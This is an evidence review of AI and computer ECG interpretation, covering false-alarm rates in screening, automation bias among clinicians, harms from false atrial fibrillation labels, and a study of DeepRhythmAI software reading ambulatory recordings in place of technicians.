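Viz HCM raises about six false flags for every correct one. A hospital that records 160 ECGs a day, each from a different person at ordinary risk, would get about eleven flags a week, and one or two of them would be correct. An echocardiogram is painless and uses no radiation, so the FDA regards the risk from false alarms as low. False alarms still take up appointments and worry people, and unclear scans may lead to an MRI. Confirming pulmonary hypertension usually requires a doctor to thread a tube into the heart.

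The low-ejection-fraction tools would raise many more false alarms for each case found if they were used to screen the general population. Carter and colleagues mention a population study in Russia in which 0.6% of people had a weak left ventricle. At that prevalence, their network would flag 51 of the 60 affected people in every 10,000, along with about 1,630 people without the condition. Checking everyone flagged would take 33 echocardiograms for each case found, compared with about three in the hospital study. Park and colleagues argue that a tool for the general population should put specificity first, as Viz HCM does with its strict cut-off, although this makes it miss many cases.

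The argument for this software is that almost nobody would find these patients otherwise. Cardiologists rarely diagnose HCM from an ECG alone, so Park and colleagues see a sensitivity of 58% as an improvement on almost zero. In their study, the software flagged nine patients a median of 2.6 years before doctors diagnosed them. *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG* estimates that 34% of its patients could have been diagnosed earlier, in one case by more than 16 years. TechTarget describes a man whom an emergency department sent home in February 2025 with a diagnosis of asthma. EchoNext flagged his ECG, an echocardiogram showed a weakened heart, and he later had a successful heart transplant.

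Results from routine use are more modest. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* reports that 5% of the ECGs Viz HCM flagged there came from patients with previously undiagnosed HCM. That is about 20 flags for each new case, although staff could presumably dismiss many of them quickly because the patient already had the diagnosis. EMJ's *AI-Enabled ECG Helps Identify Undiagnosed Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* also describes a modest number of new diagnoses in another prospective study, and a need to balance sensitivity against the number of alerts. Flagging HCM still looks worthwhile, since seven scans is not many for a treatable disease that can kill and that relatives may share, but the benefit is much less clear for a tool that needs 33 scans.

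A probability would help a non-specialist decide whom to scan first. The Engineer's *Calibrated AI tool accurately identifies hypertrophic cardiomyopathy risk* reports that researchers at Mount Sinai have converted the Viz HCM score into probabilities, such as a 60% chance of having the disease. But according to Carter and colleagues, US rules currently allow this type of device to give only a category, such as yes or no.

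Showing the raw score would be worse than showing a flag alone. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, tested EchoNext-Mini, a public relative of the commercial product, on 45,878 patients in Boston. It ranked patients by overall risk nearly as well as on its developers' test set, with an AUC of 0.790 compared with 0.820. But its average predicted risk of aortic stenosis was 40%, when only 5.1% of the patients had it. A simple correction using the prevalence in the training data removed most of the error without needing local results.

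## How wrong readings pass non-specialists and lead to wrong treatment

Clinicians who look at the trace can correct a program's mistake before it affects the patient, but they often don't because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than one should. This bias can lead a clinician to accept a false statement, such as atrial fibrillation (AF) in a patient with a normal rhythm, or to overlook a finding that the software's report leaves out. *Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (Bittencourt, 2025) gives an ECG example of each. One doctor copies a finding into the report without being able to see it on the trace, and another stops checking ST segments unless the software has flagged them.

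The second error is harder to notice, because everything in an incomplete report can be true. If an ECG shows both an acute heart attack and right bundle branch block, a conduction fault that is often harmless, and the report lists only the block, a junior doctor can find the block on the trace and stop looking. Experiments on ECGs have mostly tested the first kind of error, and the clearest evidence for the second comes from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes, so the true effect in a clinic could be quite different.

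### Nine thousand readings by junior doctors

In the largest of these experiments, described in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), Novotny, Bond and colleagues gave 100 paper ECGs to 30 junior doctors at the University Hospital Brno in the Czech Republic. Fifteen were training in cardiology and 15 in other fields such as oncology and gastroenterology, and all regularly worked in the emergency department. Twenty-three of the ECGs showed a life-threatening condition.

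Each doctor read all 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart, without feedback. In one round the ECGs had no computer diagnosis. In another, each ECG came with one suggested diagnosis, which the researchers had made wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last round each came with four suggestions, exactly one of them right. Two cardiologists graded the doctors' answers and counted "right bundle branch block" as dangerously incorrect when the trace also showed a heart attack.

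| | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right suggestion | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 30.7% | 42.3% |
| Fall in accuracy with a wrong suggestion | 43.2% | 59.0% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) when correct, no suggestion | 7.95 | 6.96 |
| Confidence when correct, right suggestion | 8.40 | 7.47 |
| Confidence when correct, wrong suggestion | 7.76 | 7.05 |
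| Correlation between confidence and accuracy, no suggestion | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correlation between confidence and accuracy, wrong suggestion | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The falls in accuracy come from *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018), a second analysis of the same readings. Cardiologists and non-cardiologists did equally well when the automated suggestion was right, but the non-cardiologists lost more accuracy when it was wrong. They also accepted more of the wrong suggestions, although with 15 doctors in each group that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

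The falls of 43% and 59% seem to be relative to accuracy with a right suggestion. Compared with no suggestion, a wrong one reduced accuracy much less. Novotny and colleagues report that the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion as with a wrong one, 4.43 times as high with four suggestions and 10.87 times as high with a right one. By these ratios, a trainee who reads 45% of ECGs correctly without help would get about 37% right with a wrong suggestion, 72% with four suggestions and 86% with a right one.

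A supervisor can't rely on a junior doctor's confidence to spot these mistakes. Bond and colleagues found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and a wrong suggestion weakened the relationship further. The cardiology trainees were more confident than the others even when their answers were dangerously wrong. They also trained a model to predict whether a reading was correct from the doctor's confidence, age, experience and specialty. It was right 64.7% of the time, only 6.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

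Both groups did better with four suggestions than with none. Novotny and colleagues think a list stops doctors from fixing on the first idea and makes them compare alternatives. That may be true, but the list always contained the right answer, so a doctor could reach it by elimination. This round also came last, when the doctors had already seen every ECG twice.

A more realistic list of suggested diagnoses has helped less. *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of a system in which readers first enter what they see on the trace, and a program then lists every diagnosis with at least half its criteria met. Readers were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% when they read ECGs as usual, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). A reading took ten and a half minutes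 instead of less than two, partly because the system was new to them. Of the 139 lists the paper breaks down, only 53 (38%) contained the right diagnosis.

### When the reading survives and the treatment changes

The computer's reading on an ECG printout can be hard to dismiss even for a doctor who disagrees with it, though many clinicians believe they ignore it. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British doctors, most of whom distrusted current ECG programs. Some had learned as students to disregard them. One junior doctor said "I was terrified" when describing a vain search for a heart attack that the machine had reported.

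An American trial suggests that a computer reading can affect doctors' treatment decisions even when it barely changes how they interpret the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine a short case history and an ECG. Some copies carried a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, and the rest carried none. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those given the false reading recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the figures were 54% and 25%.

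Perhaps doubtful residents treated the printout as a second opinion, which made them willing to act. The trial used a single ECG, so the size of the effect may not generalise. Still, the result means that experiments that score only the reading, including the one in Brno, can miss some of the harm.

### Where a false label of atrial fibrillation goes

Patients with atrial fibrillation (AF) often take anticoagulants (blood thinners), which lower the risk of stroke but can cause serious bleeding. A patient who is given them after a wrong diagnosis of AF takes on the risk of bleeding for no benefit.

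Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-read 2,298 ECGs that a program had labelled as AF. The label was wrong on 442 (19%), from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who had ordered the ECG failed to correct it. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control the rhythm, 90 had unnecessary tests, and 43 were given a final diagnosis of paroxysmal AF, the kind that comes and goes. That diagnosis is particularly hard to remove, because a later normal ECG doesn't contradict it.

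Later accounts of this study don't always match it. Bittencourt writes that doctors left more than two-thirds of the false labels uncorrected and that a third of the cases led to inappropriate drugs, but the original figures are 24% and 10%. Lindow and colleagues report that management changed in 42% of patients, but that is 39 of the 92 patients whose false labels went uncorrected, not of all 382. In the original study, doctors caught about three-quarters of the mistakes, and the ones they missed nearly always led to unnecessary care.

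In Swedish primary care, Lindow and colleagues studied 89 patients whose ECGs a computer had falsely labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter. The records included the doctor's own interpretation for 77 of them, and in 36 of those cases (47%) the doctor had accepted the label. Nearly half of the 89 had come for a routine visit and only 3% for palpitations, so their symptoms gave little hint of whether the label was right. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of the false label. The records showed no major bleeding, but twelve patients are too few for that to be reassuring. Five of the twelve later received the correct diagnosis. If the other seven stayed on the drug for five years, we would expect about one major bleed among them, based on the rates that Lindow and colleagues cite (2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year).

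Lindow and colleagues point out that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient. The next doctor sees "atrial fibrillation" in a list of past illnesses, usually without the trace that led to it, and has little reason to look for it. An irregular pulse caused by harmless premature beats may then seem to confirm the diagnosis.

Errors in an earlier ECG or its report can also mislead doctors, who judge a new ECG partly by comparing it with an earlier one. If the earlier report wrongly listed damage from an old heart attack, a doctor may dismiss real new damage as old. If someone mixed up the electrodes during the earlier recording, a healthy heart may appear to have changed. Both mistakes are plausible, but there is little evidence on how often they happen.

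Finally, the label can end up in the data that developers use to train new software. Hospital archives pair each ECG with its final report, which is often the program's unchanged draft, as Chiu and colleagues found at Cedars-Sinai. In the Swedish data, for example, at least 36 of the roughly 935 labels of AF or flutter that remained after doctors' corrections were wrong, or about one in 26.

That is a small share, but the program's false labels were concentrated on traces with premature beats. A network can copy consistent mistakes like these, and a test on the same archive wouldn't reveal them. Nobody appears to have traced a particular mistake from an old program into a new one, so the size of this effect is unknown.

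### How often the software has to be right

The usual reply is that programs are right more often than wrong and that non-specialists need the help, and good evidence supports it. In Brno, correct advice helped the least experienced participants most, and a printed reading also made primary care physicians and nurses more accurate. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* that an AI system raised junior doctors' average ECG scores from 24.3% to 30.9% but did not improve senior doctors' scores.

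Whether the help outweighs the harm depends on how often the software is wrong, and a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarise, allows a rough calculation. Its participants were residents in internal medicine. On ECGs where the computer was right, they were correct 68% of the time with its reading and 53% without it, a gain of 15 points. Where the computer was wrong, they were correct 48% of the time with its reading and 57% without it, a loss of 9 points. If e is the share of the software's readings that are wrong, the average change in accuracy is:

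Change = 15 × (1 − e) − 9 × e = 15 − 24e

| Share of readings that are wrong | Where such a share occurs | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Labels of AF or flutter in Swedish primary care | +12.8 |
| 39.5% | All ECGs in the Wrocław study by Kraik and colleagues | +5.5 |
| 62.5% | Break-even point | 0 |
| 74% | Reports of complete heart block by the ECG-GPT model | −2.8 |

On average, then, a program helps these readers even if it makes as many mistakes as the one in Wrocław. In the Brno experiment, trainees were also more accurate in the round with a single suggestion than in the round with none, although half of the suggestions were wrong.

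The last row matters more for patient safety because a clinician acts on a single statement, which may be wrong far more often than the program's readings overall. The calculation also uses an average effect from one group of residents and gives every error equal weight.

Bittencourt argues that better software could increase automation bias, because people rely more on a system that is usually right. The 9-point loss would then grow as the error rate e falls, but the average effect would stay positive for accurate software. Suppose the software is wrong on 5% of ECGs and its mistakes fool every resident, including the 57% who would have read those ECGs correctly. The loss is then 57 points on one ECG in 20, or 2.9 points overall, compared with a gain of about 14 from the other ECGs. However, nobody in such a hospital would catch the software's remaining mistakes.

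Computer readings also appeal to physicians because they save time. Lindow and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated cases in which the readings improved primary care physicians' diagnoses and cut their reading time by a quarter. But two of the ECGs had a wrong rhythm statement, and only 24% of the physicians corrected one and 10% the other.

### Losing the skill to disagree

If clinicians rely on software for years, they may become worse at reading ECGs without it. The evidence comes from outside ECG reading. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their centres introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it. The study had no control group, and some of the fall could be due to changes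 in the kind of patients or in which procedures were done without AI. The evidence is preliminary, and it is unclear whether the loss lasts.

The doctors whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed worried that automated diagnoses would erode skill in reading ECGs, especially among juniors who have never worked without them. A few accepted this as a normal effect of technology, and others thought that software that marks the relevant part of the trace could teach people to read ECGs. Many non-specialists have little of this skill to begin with, however, so their problem may be that they never acquire it. Lindow and colleagues cite a study in which primary care residents' ECG skills did not improve over time. Loss of skill would matter most among the cardiologists who are supposed to catch mistakes.

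Experience offers only limited protection against wrong advice. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, many more than a real system would produce. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so the problem may come more from taking advice under uncertainty than from computers.

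### Remedies

Evidence from radiology suggests that asking clinicians to read the ECG before they see the software's answer may do little to protect them from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers altered some of the AI's output so that it was plausible but wrong. It misled radiologists in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw the AI's answer first, and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they read the image first. In those 61 cases, the radiologists abandoned their own correct readings. Reading first may still preserve skill, and it leaves a record of what the clinician thought. The system that Cairns and colleagues tested also made people read first, and its benefit was uncertain.

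In the same radiology experiment, explanations of the AI's output reduced both rates, but a larger trial in 2023 was less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 572 clinicians judged cases of respiratory failure from X-rays and clinical information, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Systematically biased AI lowered this to 61.7%, and adding an explanation raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Explanations of ECG software can be similarly unhelpful, as with the network whose maps highlighted the QRS complex whether it was right or wrong.

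Highlighting the relevant segments of an ECG seems to help less than simply printing the diagnosis. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, tested 23 German physicians, with these average scores:

| Help | Accuracy | Share of viewing time on the relevant segments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 31% |
| Highlighted segments | 66% | 50% |
| Written diagnosis | 80% | 32% |

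With highlighting, the physicians spent more time looking at the right places, but the gain in accuracy over no help was not statistically significant. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore. The advice was always correct, so the study didn't test whether highlighting makes a wrong answer easier to reject, which is the main reason to want it. When the physicians were given a written diagnosis that was always correct, their accuracy was still only 80%. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the evidence on the trace, and that combining the two kinds of help might work better.

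Displaying the software's certainty could warn readers about doubtful answers. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues asked 91 clinicians, including paramedics and nurses, whether each of 36 ECGs showed a heart attack with ST elevation. Most of the ECGs carried an invented "certainty index" for that diagnosis. The abstract concludes that displaying an index improved accuracy, but by the paper's own counts, clinicians were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with an index (73.7%) and 574 of 727 without one (79.0%). Combining these counts with the paper's odds ratios gives an accuracy of about 81% with a low index, 75% with a medium one and 65% with a high one.

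A high index may have led people to see heart attacks that weren't there, since 24 of the 36 ECGs didn't meet the criteria. However, accuracy hardly differed between indices that fitted the ECG and indices that didn't, so some of the gap may be due to harder ECGs. The experiment didn't test a calibrated index, but it suggests that a high index on a wrong answer can make misreading more likely.

AI training hasn't been enough to protect physicians from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, also falls outside ECG reading. According to Sánchez, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, but those who received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had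 no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

Training in ECG reading itself has a better record. *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm*, a page by GE HealthCare, which sells ECG machines, cites the systematic review of 78 studies, in which median accuracy was 54% before training and 67% after. Better readers are more likely to spot a wrong printout, though even the cardiology trainees in Brno accepted almost a third of the wrong suggestions.

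The most practical remedy may be to have a specialist re-read the ECG at the point where a mistake becomes dangerous. In Sweden, every patient who starts an anticoagulant goes to a specialist anticoagulation service, and Lindow and colleagues suggest that doctors there with strong ECG skills should re-read the trace. In nine of the Swedish cases the primary care doctor had asked a cardiologist, who corrected the label every time. The workload would be manageable, since a region of 200,000 people produced 988 patients labelled with AF or flutter in six months, about eight per working day, and only some of them would be starting the drug. But this check would catch only false diagnoses of AF or flutter, because if the software misses AF, nobody prescribes an anticoagulant and the trace never reaches the service.

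## Long recordings read by software instead of technicians

A two-week recording contains too many heartbeats for anyone to read one by one, so a technician working with software has usually picked out the parts for a physician to review. Some developers now propose having software do this without the technician.

### From the recorder to the report

Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, describe how an American testing service usually processes recordings. A program finds every beat and labels possible arrhythmias (abnormal rhythms). A certified technician then goes through the whole recording, checks each labelled event, and corrects labels caused by movement or a loose electrode. The technician also checks the trace where the patient pressed the symptom button and where the heart was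 fastest or slowest, then selects episodes for a report to the physician who ordered the test.

The amount of human checking varies. In the screening trial behind *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, a neural network proposed the findings, technicians at the monitoring company iRhythm reviewed them, and the study team in Oxford accepted the report without re-reading the trace. *Design and rationale of the RISC-trial* describes a more cautious routine for patients who have fainted: an experienced clinician analyses each recording on an AI platform, and a second expert checks the result.

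Physicians usually see only selected strips from a long recording, whether or not a technician has gone through the rest. Direct-to-physician reporting removes the technician, so software alone selects the episodes that anyone sees.

### How DeepRhythmAI labels a recording

The best evidence on replacing technicians with software concerns DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. One network finds the QRS complexes and marks stretches that are too noisy to read. Six others then label each beat, three using a long stretch of the recording, including the trend in heart rate, and three using the detailed shape of the signal around the beat. The software averages the six outputs and converts the sequence of beat labels into rhythms.

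A loose electrode can look just like a stopped heart, so the software uses a separate network for gaps of more than two seconds between beats. The developers trained this network on 11,670 strips with real pauses and 20,292 strips with noise or electrode faults. They trained the main networks on 1.7 million five-minute strips and then on about 60,000 shorter ones, all from earlier patients' recordings.

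### Two readings of 14,606 recordings

Networks had already matched cardiologists on short strips. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes one with an F1 score of 0.837, compared with 0.780 for the average cardiologist, but adds that independent prospective validation is still limited. Scores on short strips don't show how many patients would go home with a missed diagnosis after two weeks of monitoring, which Johnson and colleagues set out to measure.

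The researchers used recordings from 14,606 patients whom American clinics had monitored between 2016 and 2019, for 14 days on average. As part of their routine work, 167 technicians had already read these recordings with an older program. The researchers then ran DeepRhythmAI on the same 211,010 days of data, none of which it had processed before.

No panel of cardiologists could read all the recordings in full, so a script searched randomly chosen ones for arrhythmias labelled by the software, the technicians or both, and cut out 34-second strips. For each type of arrhythmia, it took at most one strip per patient from the software's labels and one from the technicians'. Of the 5,235 strips, 2,236 were for critical arrhythmias. Seventeen panels of three readers, most of them cardiologists, labelled the strips beat by beat without knowing why the script had chosen them. The strips together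 last about 49 hours. Labelling them took more than 1,500 hours, according to Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence for Direct-To-Physician Reporting of Ambulatory Electrocardiography*.

Five findings counted as critical:

- ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the lower chambers that can be fatal, for at least 10 seconds
- atrial fibrillation (AF) for at least 30 seconds
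- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles, for at least 30 seconds
- a pause without a heartbeat of at least 3.5 seconds
- complete heart block of any length

The table compares the two readers with the panels:

| Finding | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, technicians | PPV, software | PPV, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All critical arrhythmias (average) | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
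| Ventricular tachycardia | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

The software found more of every type of arrhythmia than the technicians did. Johnson and colleagues counted an arrhythmia as missed only if the reader overlooked every episode of it in the recording, because a patient with seven episodes of AF gets the same diagnosis even if the report shows only five. By this count, the software missed 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3.

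The paper puts the technicians' risk of missing a critical arrhythmia at 14 times the software's in one place and 17 times in another. The first figure counts an arrhythmia as missed unless the reader named it correctly, which gives rates of 44.3 per 1,000 for technicians and 3.2 for the software. The second doesn't count it as missed if the reader gave it the name of another critical arrhythmia, since the physician would still have seen the strip. The rates then fall to 39.4 and 2.3, and the ratio rises because the software's rate falls by more than a quarter and the technicians' by only about a ninth.

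But the software raised more false alarms, at 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5 for the technicians. Over 14 days, that is about one false alarm in every six recordings for the software and one in every 14 for the technicians. The paper also reports rates of 6.3% and 2.3% over whole recordings, or about one in 16 and one in 43, and doesn't explain why these are lower. By either measure, the software raised about two and a half times as many false alarms as the technicians.

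### What 1,000 patients would get

The published percentages are enough to estimate how common each arrhythmia was. For ventricular tachycardia, the software's sensitivity, specificity (98.2%) and PPV fit together only if about seven patients in 1,000 had it. The same calculation for the other arrhythmias gives these approximate numbers per 1,000 patients:

| Finding | Patients who have it | Missed by software | Missed by technicians | False alarms, software | False alarms, technicians |
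|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia | 7 | under 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 127 | 1 | 12 | 27 | 14 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 60 | 2 | 22 | 24 | 18 |
| Pause of 3.5 seconds or more | 30 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Complete heart block | 8 | under 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The misses add up to about 3 for the software and 46 for the technicians, close to the published totals, so the estimates are probably sound. The false alarms include cases where the reader mistook one critical arrhythmia for another.

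Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardia, which is often unpleasant but seldom dangerous, so calling the misses "critical" makes the headline figure sound somewhat worse than it is. But for the three findings that can kill or call for a pacemaker (ventricular tachycardia, long pauses and complete block), the technicians missed about 12 patients in 1,000, while the software missed fewer than one in 1,000.

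Those three findings also account for most of the software's extra false alarms, about 41 compared with 5. A physician would receive about 25 reports of ventricular tachycardia per 1,000 patients, and 18 of them would be wrong. Each false report would be alarming, and the physician would have to recognise from half a minute of trace that it showed only movement or a less dangerous rhythm.

The software and the technicians had similar F1 scores (82.7% and 81.5%), a measure that gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms. For ventricular tachycardia, the technicians scored much higher than the software (66.0% and 42.6%). The case for the software therefore depends on treating a miss as much worse than a false alarm. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues defend this in their blog post, arguing that a miss may never be discovered, whereas the cardiologist who receives the report can correct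 a false alarm.

### Why technicians miss so much

The technicians' results also reflect the performance of their software, because they checked the labels assigned by an older program and searched for anything it had overlooked. In the arrhythmias the technicians missed, the beat positions found by the older program and by DeepRhythmAI overlapped by 98%. The older program had therefore usually found the beats, and the mistake was in how it or the technician interpreted them.

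Johnson and colleagues also blame the technicians' misses on fatigue, time pressure and the limits of human memory. In their study, the software's advantage grew with the length of the recording. The technicians' risk of a miss was 7.8 times the software's in recordings of one or two days, 9.1 times in those of three to seven days and 17.9 times in longer ones. This trend fits their explanation, but it is less certain than it looks because the confidence intervals overlap (3.1 to 19.8 for the shortest recordings and 11.9 to 26.9 for the longest).

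In a follow-up on the same patients, *Detection of indication-relevant and incidental arrhythmias on ambulatory ECG recordings*, Johnson, McIntyre and colleagues (2025) examined whether the extra arrhythmias mattered for the problem that had led to monitoring. In people monitored for fainting or dizziness, the technicians detected 54.6% of the relevant arrhythmias and the software 99.4%. In people monitored for palpitations, AF or stroke, the technicians detected 67.9% and the software 99.5%. The technicians did worse here than on the critical arrhythmias alone, probably because the relevant findings included shorter pauses and other milder rhythms that a busy technician might overlook or think not worth reporting.

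### Could the software safely replace the technician?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that software could replace the technicians. Their argument relies partly on a benchmark from the guidelines on troponin, the blood test for heart attacks. Under those guidelines, a single test can be used to rule out serious trouble if its negative predictive value (NPV) is at least 99% and its positive predictive value (PPV) is at least 70%. The software meets the benchmark, with an NPV of 99.9% and a PPV of 71.3%. But the technicians also meet it, at 99.1% and 82.7%, so the benchmark can't show that replacing them is an improvement. The software's PPV for ventricular tachycardia is also far below the benchmark.

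The NPV figures also make performance look better than it is, because they are averages over five arrhythmias, most of which are rare. This is how technicians can have an NPV of 99.1% and still miss 44 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients. NPV depends on prevalence, but this affects only the absolute figures, not the comparison between the software and the technicians, because both read recordings from the same patients.

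Arrhythmias that both the software and the technicians missed are a bigger gap, since the panels judged only strips that at least one of them had picked out. If their mistakes were unrelated, there would be very few of these. The software missed about 1.5% of the known arrhythmias, and 1.5% of the technicians' 44 misses per 1,000 patients is less than one per 1,000. But faint or noisy signals are hard for both, so the true number is probably higher. If both had missed another five per 1,000, the totals would be 8.2 for the software and 49.3 for the technicians, and the ratio would fall from 14 to 6. The software would still find 41 more arrhythmias per 1,000 patients. Its lead is therefore secure, but its miss rate of 3.2 per 1,000 is a minimum and "14 times" is probably too high.

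All the recordings came from Medicalgorithmics' own two-lead recorder, the PocketECG. Both the absolute figures and the software's advantage over technicians could be different on a single-lead patch, since other networks have lost much of their accuracy when given fewer leads. In May 2025 the FDA extended its clearance of DeepRhythmAI to single-lead patches, based on tests with the company's own database.

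The panels may have been biased towards DeepRhythmAI's reading, because their strips already carried its beat marks, though not its labels. The effect is probably small, since they could move, add or delete marks, and the old program's marks were nearly the same. The scoring rules may also have favoured the software. For the sustained fast rhythms, a label had to match at least 80% of the panel's, and a technician preparing a clinical report has little reason to mark exactly where an episode starts and stops. On the other hand, the technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, and the software didn't.

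Company employees co-wrote the paper and wrote the program that selected the strips. One of them did the statistical analysis with the lead author, who receives consulting fees from the company. The steering group met without company employees, the analysis followed a plan written in advance, and the panels didn't know which reader had flagged a strip. An independent repeat would still be valuable, but any resulting bias seems unlikely to explain the difference between 44 misses and 3.

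The larger gap in the evidence is that no physician received one of these reports and acted on it. Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues assume that a cardiologist will reject the false alarms, but the physician who ordered the test may not be a cardiologist, and doctors often accept a printed diagnosis. For AF, the benefit still seems to outweigh the harm. Compared with technicians, the software would find about 11 more real cases per 1,000 patients and add about 13 false ones. If doctors failed to catch a quarter of the false ones, as in the study by Bogun and colleagues, about three more patients would end up with a false diagnosis. For ventricular tachycardia, the software would find two or three more real cases and add 16 false alarms, and a doctor who can't read the strip may send all of these patients to hospital.

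One compromise is to have technicians check only what the software flags. On the estimates above, they would review a little over 300 findings per 1,000 patients instead of 14,000 days of trace. This should keep nearly all of the software's sensitivity and remove many of its false alarms, though the study didn't test it. The company has sometimes sounded closer to this approach than to replacing technicians. In a 2024 announcement reprinted by HMP Global Learning Network, its chief technology officer, Przemysław Tadla, spoke of "augmenting the capabilities of ECG technicians and cardiologists".

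The FDA's terms are also more cautious than the paper. They describe DeepRhythmAI as a tool for qualified professionals to "review and confirm the analytic result", never as the sole means of diagnosis. They don't require a technician, so a physician who checks the flagged strips might satisfy them. But they exclude alarm devices, so the near-real-time warnings that Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues hope will save lives would need a separate clearance. Innolitics' *DeepRhythmAI* (2025) reproduces the documents for a newer version, cleared in December 2025 with the same intended use.

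### Filters for implanted recorders

An implantable loop recorder is a device smaller than an AAA battery that a doctor places under the skin, usually after unexplained fainting or a stroke without a clear cause. It can monitor one ECG lead for up to three years. When it detects a possible arrhythmia, it stores a short recording and sends it to the clinic. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, cite registries in which up to 80% of these detections were false.

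A few patients produce most of the alerts. In a random sample of 1,140 American patients reported by HCPLive (2026), the median was five alerts per patient, but the mean was nearly 23, for a total of 25,826.

Manufacturers now run software on the transmitted recordings to filter out false detections. This software has a narrower task than DeepRhythmAI because it only checks what the recorder has already flagged. It can't find arrhythmias that the recorder missed, and it can discard real ones by mistake.

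Bisignani and colleagues, some of whom work for the manufacturer Biotronik, tested the company's SmartECG filter on 61,517 recordings from 368 patients. The filter classed 42.8% of them as false. Trained reviewers at five hospitals needed about 34 seconds per recording, so the filter would cut review time from 83 to 48 minutes per patient per year. Three physicians judged a sample of 2,000 recordings and found a real arrhythmia in 708. The filter rejected 15 of these, including 5 of the 114 with AF (4.4%), and the researchers estimated that it loses 2.6% of real arrhythmias overall.

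These losses are partly offset because a loop recorder usually has more than one chance to detect an arrhythmia. For 12 of the 15 patients, the filter let through the same type of arrhythmia before the rejected recording or within three days of it, and another patient had a real pause that got through on the same day. The remaining two had no further recordings of that arrhythmia to evaluate. A patient with a single short episode in three years is the most likely to lose a diagnosis this way.

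Manufacturers' own figures for other filters look even better, but they use different denominators:

| Filter and setting | What it removed | Real arrhythmias lost |
|---|---|---|
| Biotronik SmartECG, 368 patients | 42.8% of all recordings | 2.6%, and 4.4% for AF |
| Abbott Assert-IQ, 135 patients with known AF | 72.6% of false AF episodes | None |
| Medtronic AccuRhythm, company figures | 88.2% of false AF alerts, 97.4% of false pauses | 1% of AF alerts, no pauses |
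| Medtronic AccuRhythm, four Scottish hospitals | 28.6% of all alerts | Not measured |

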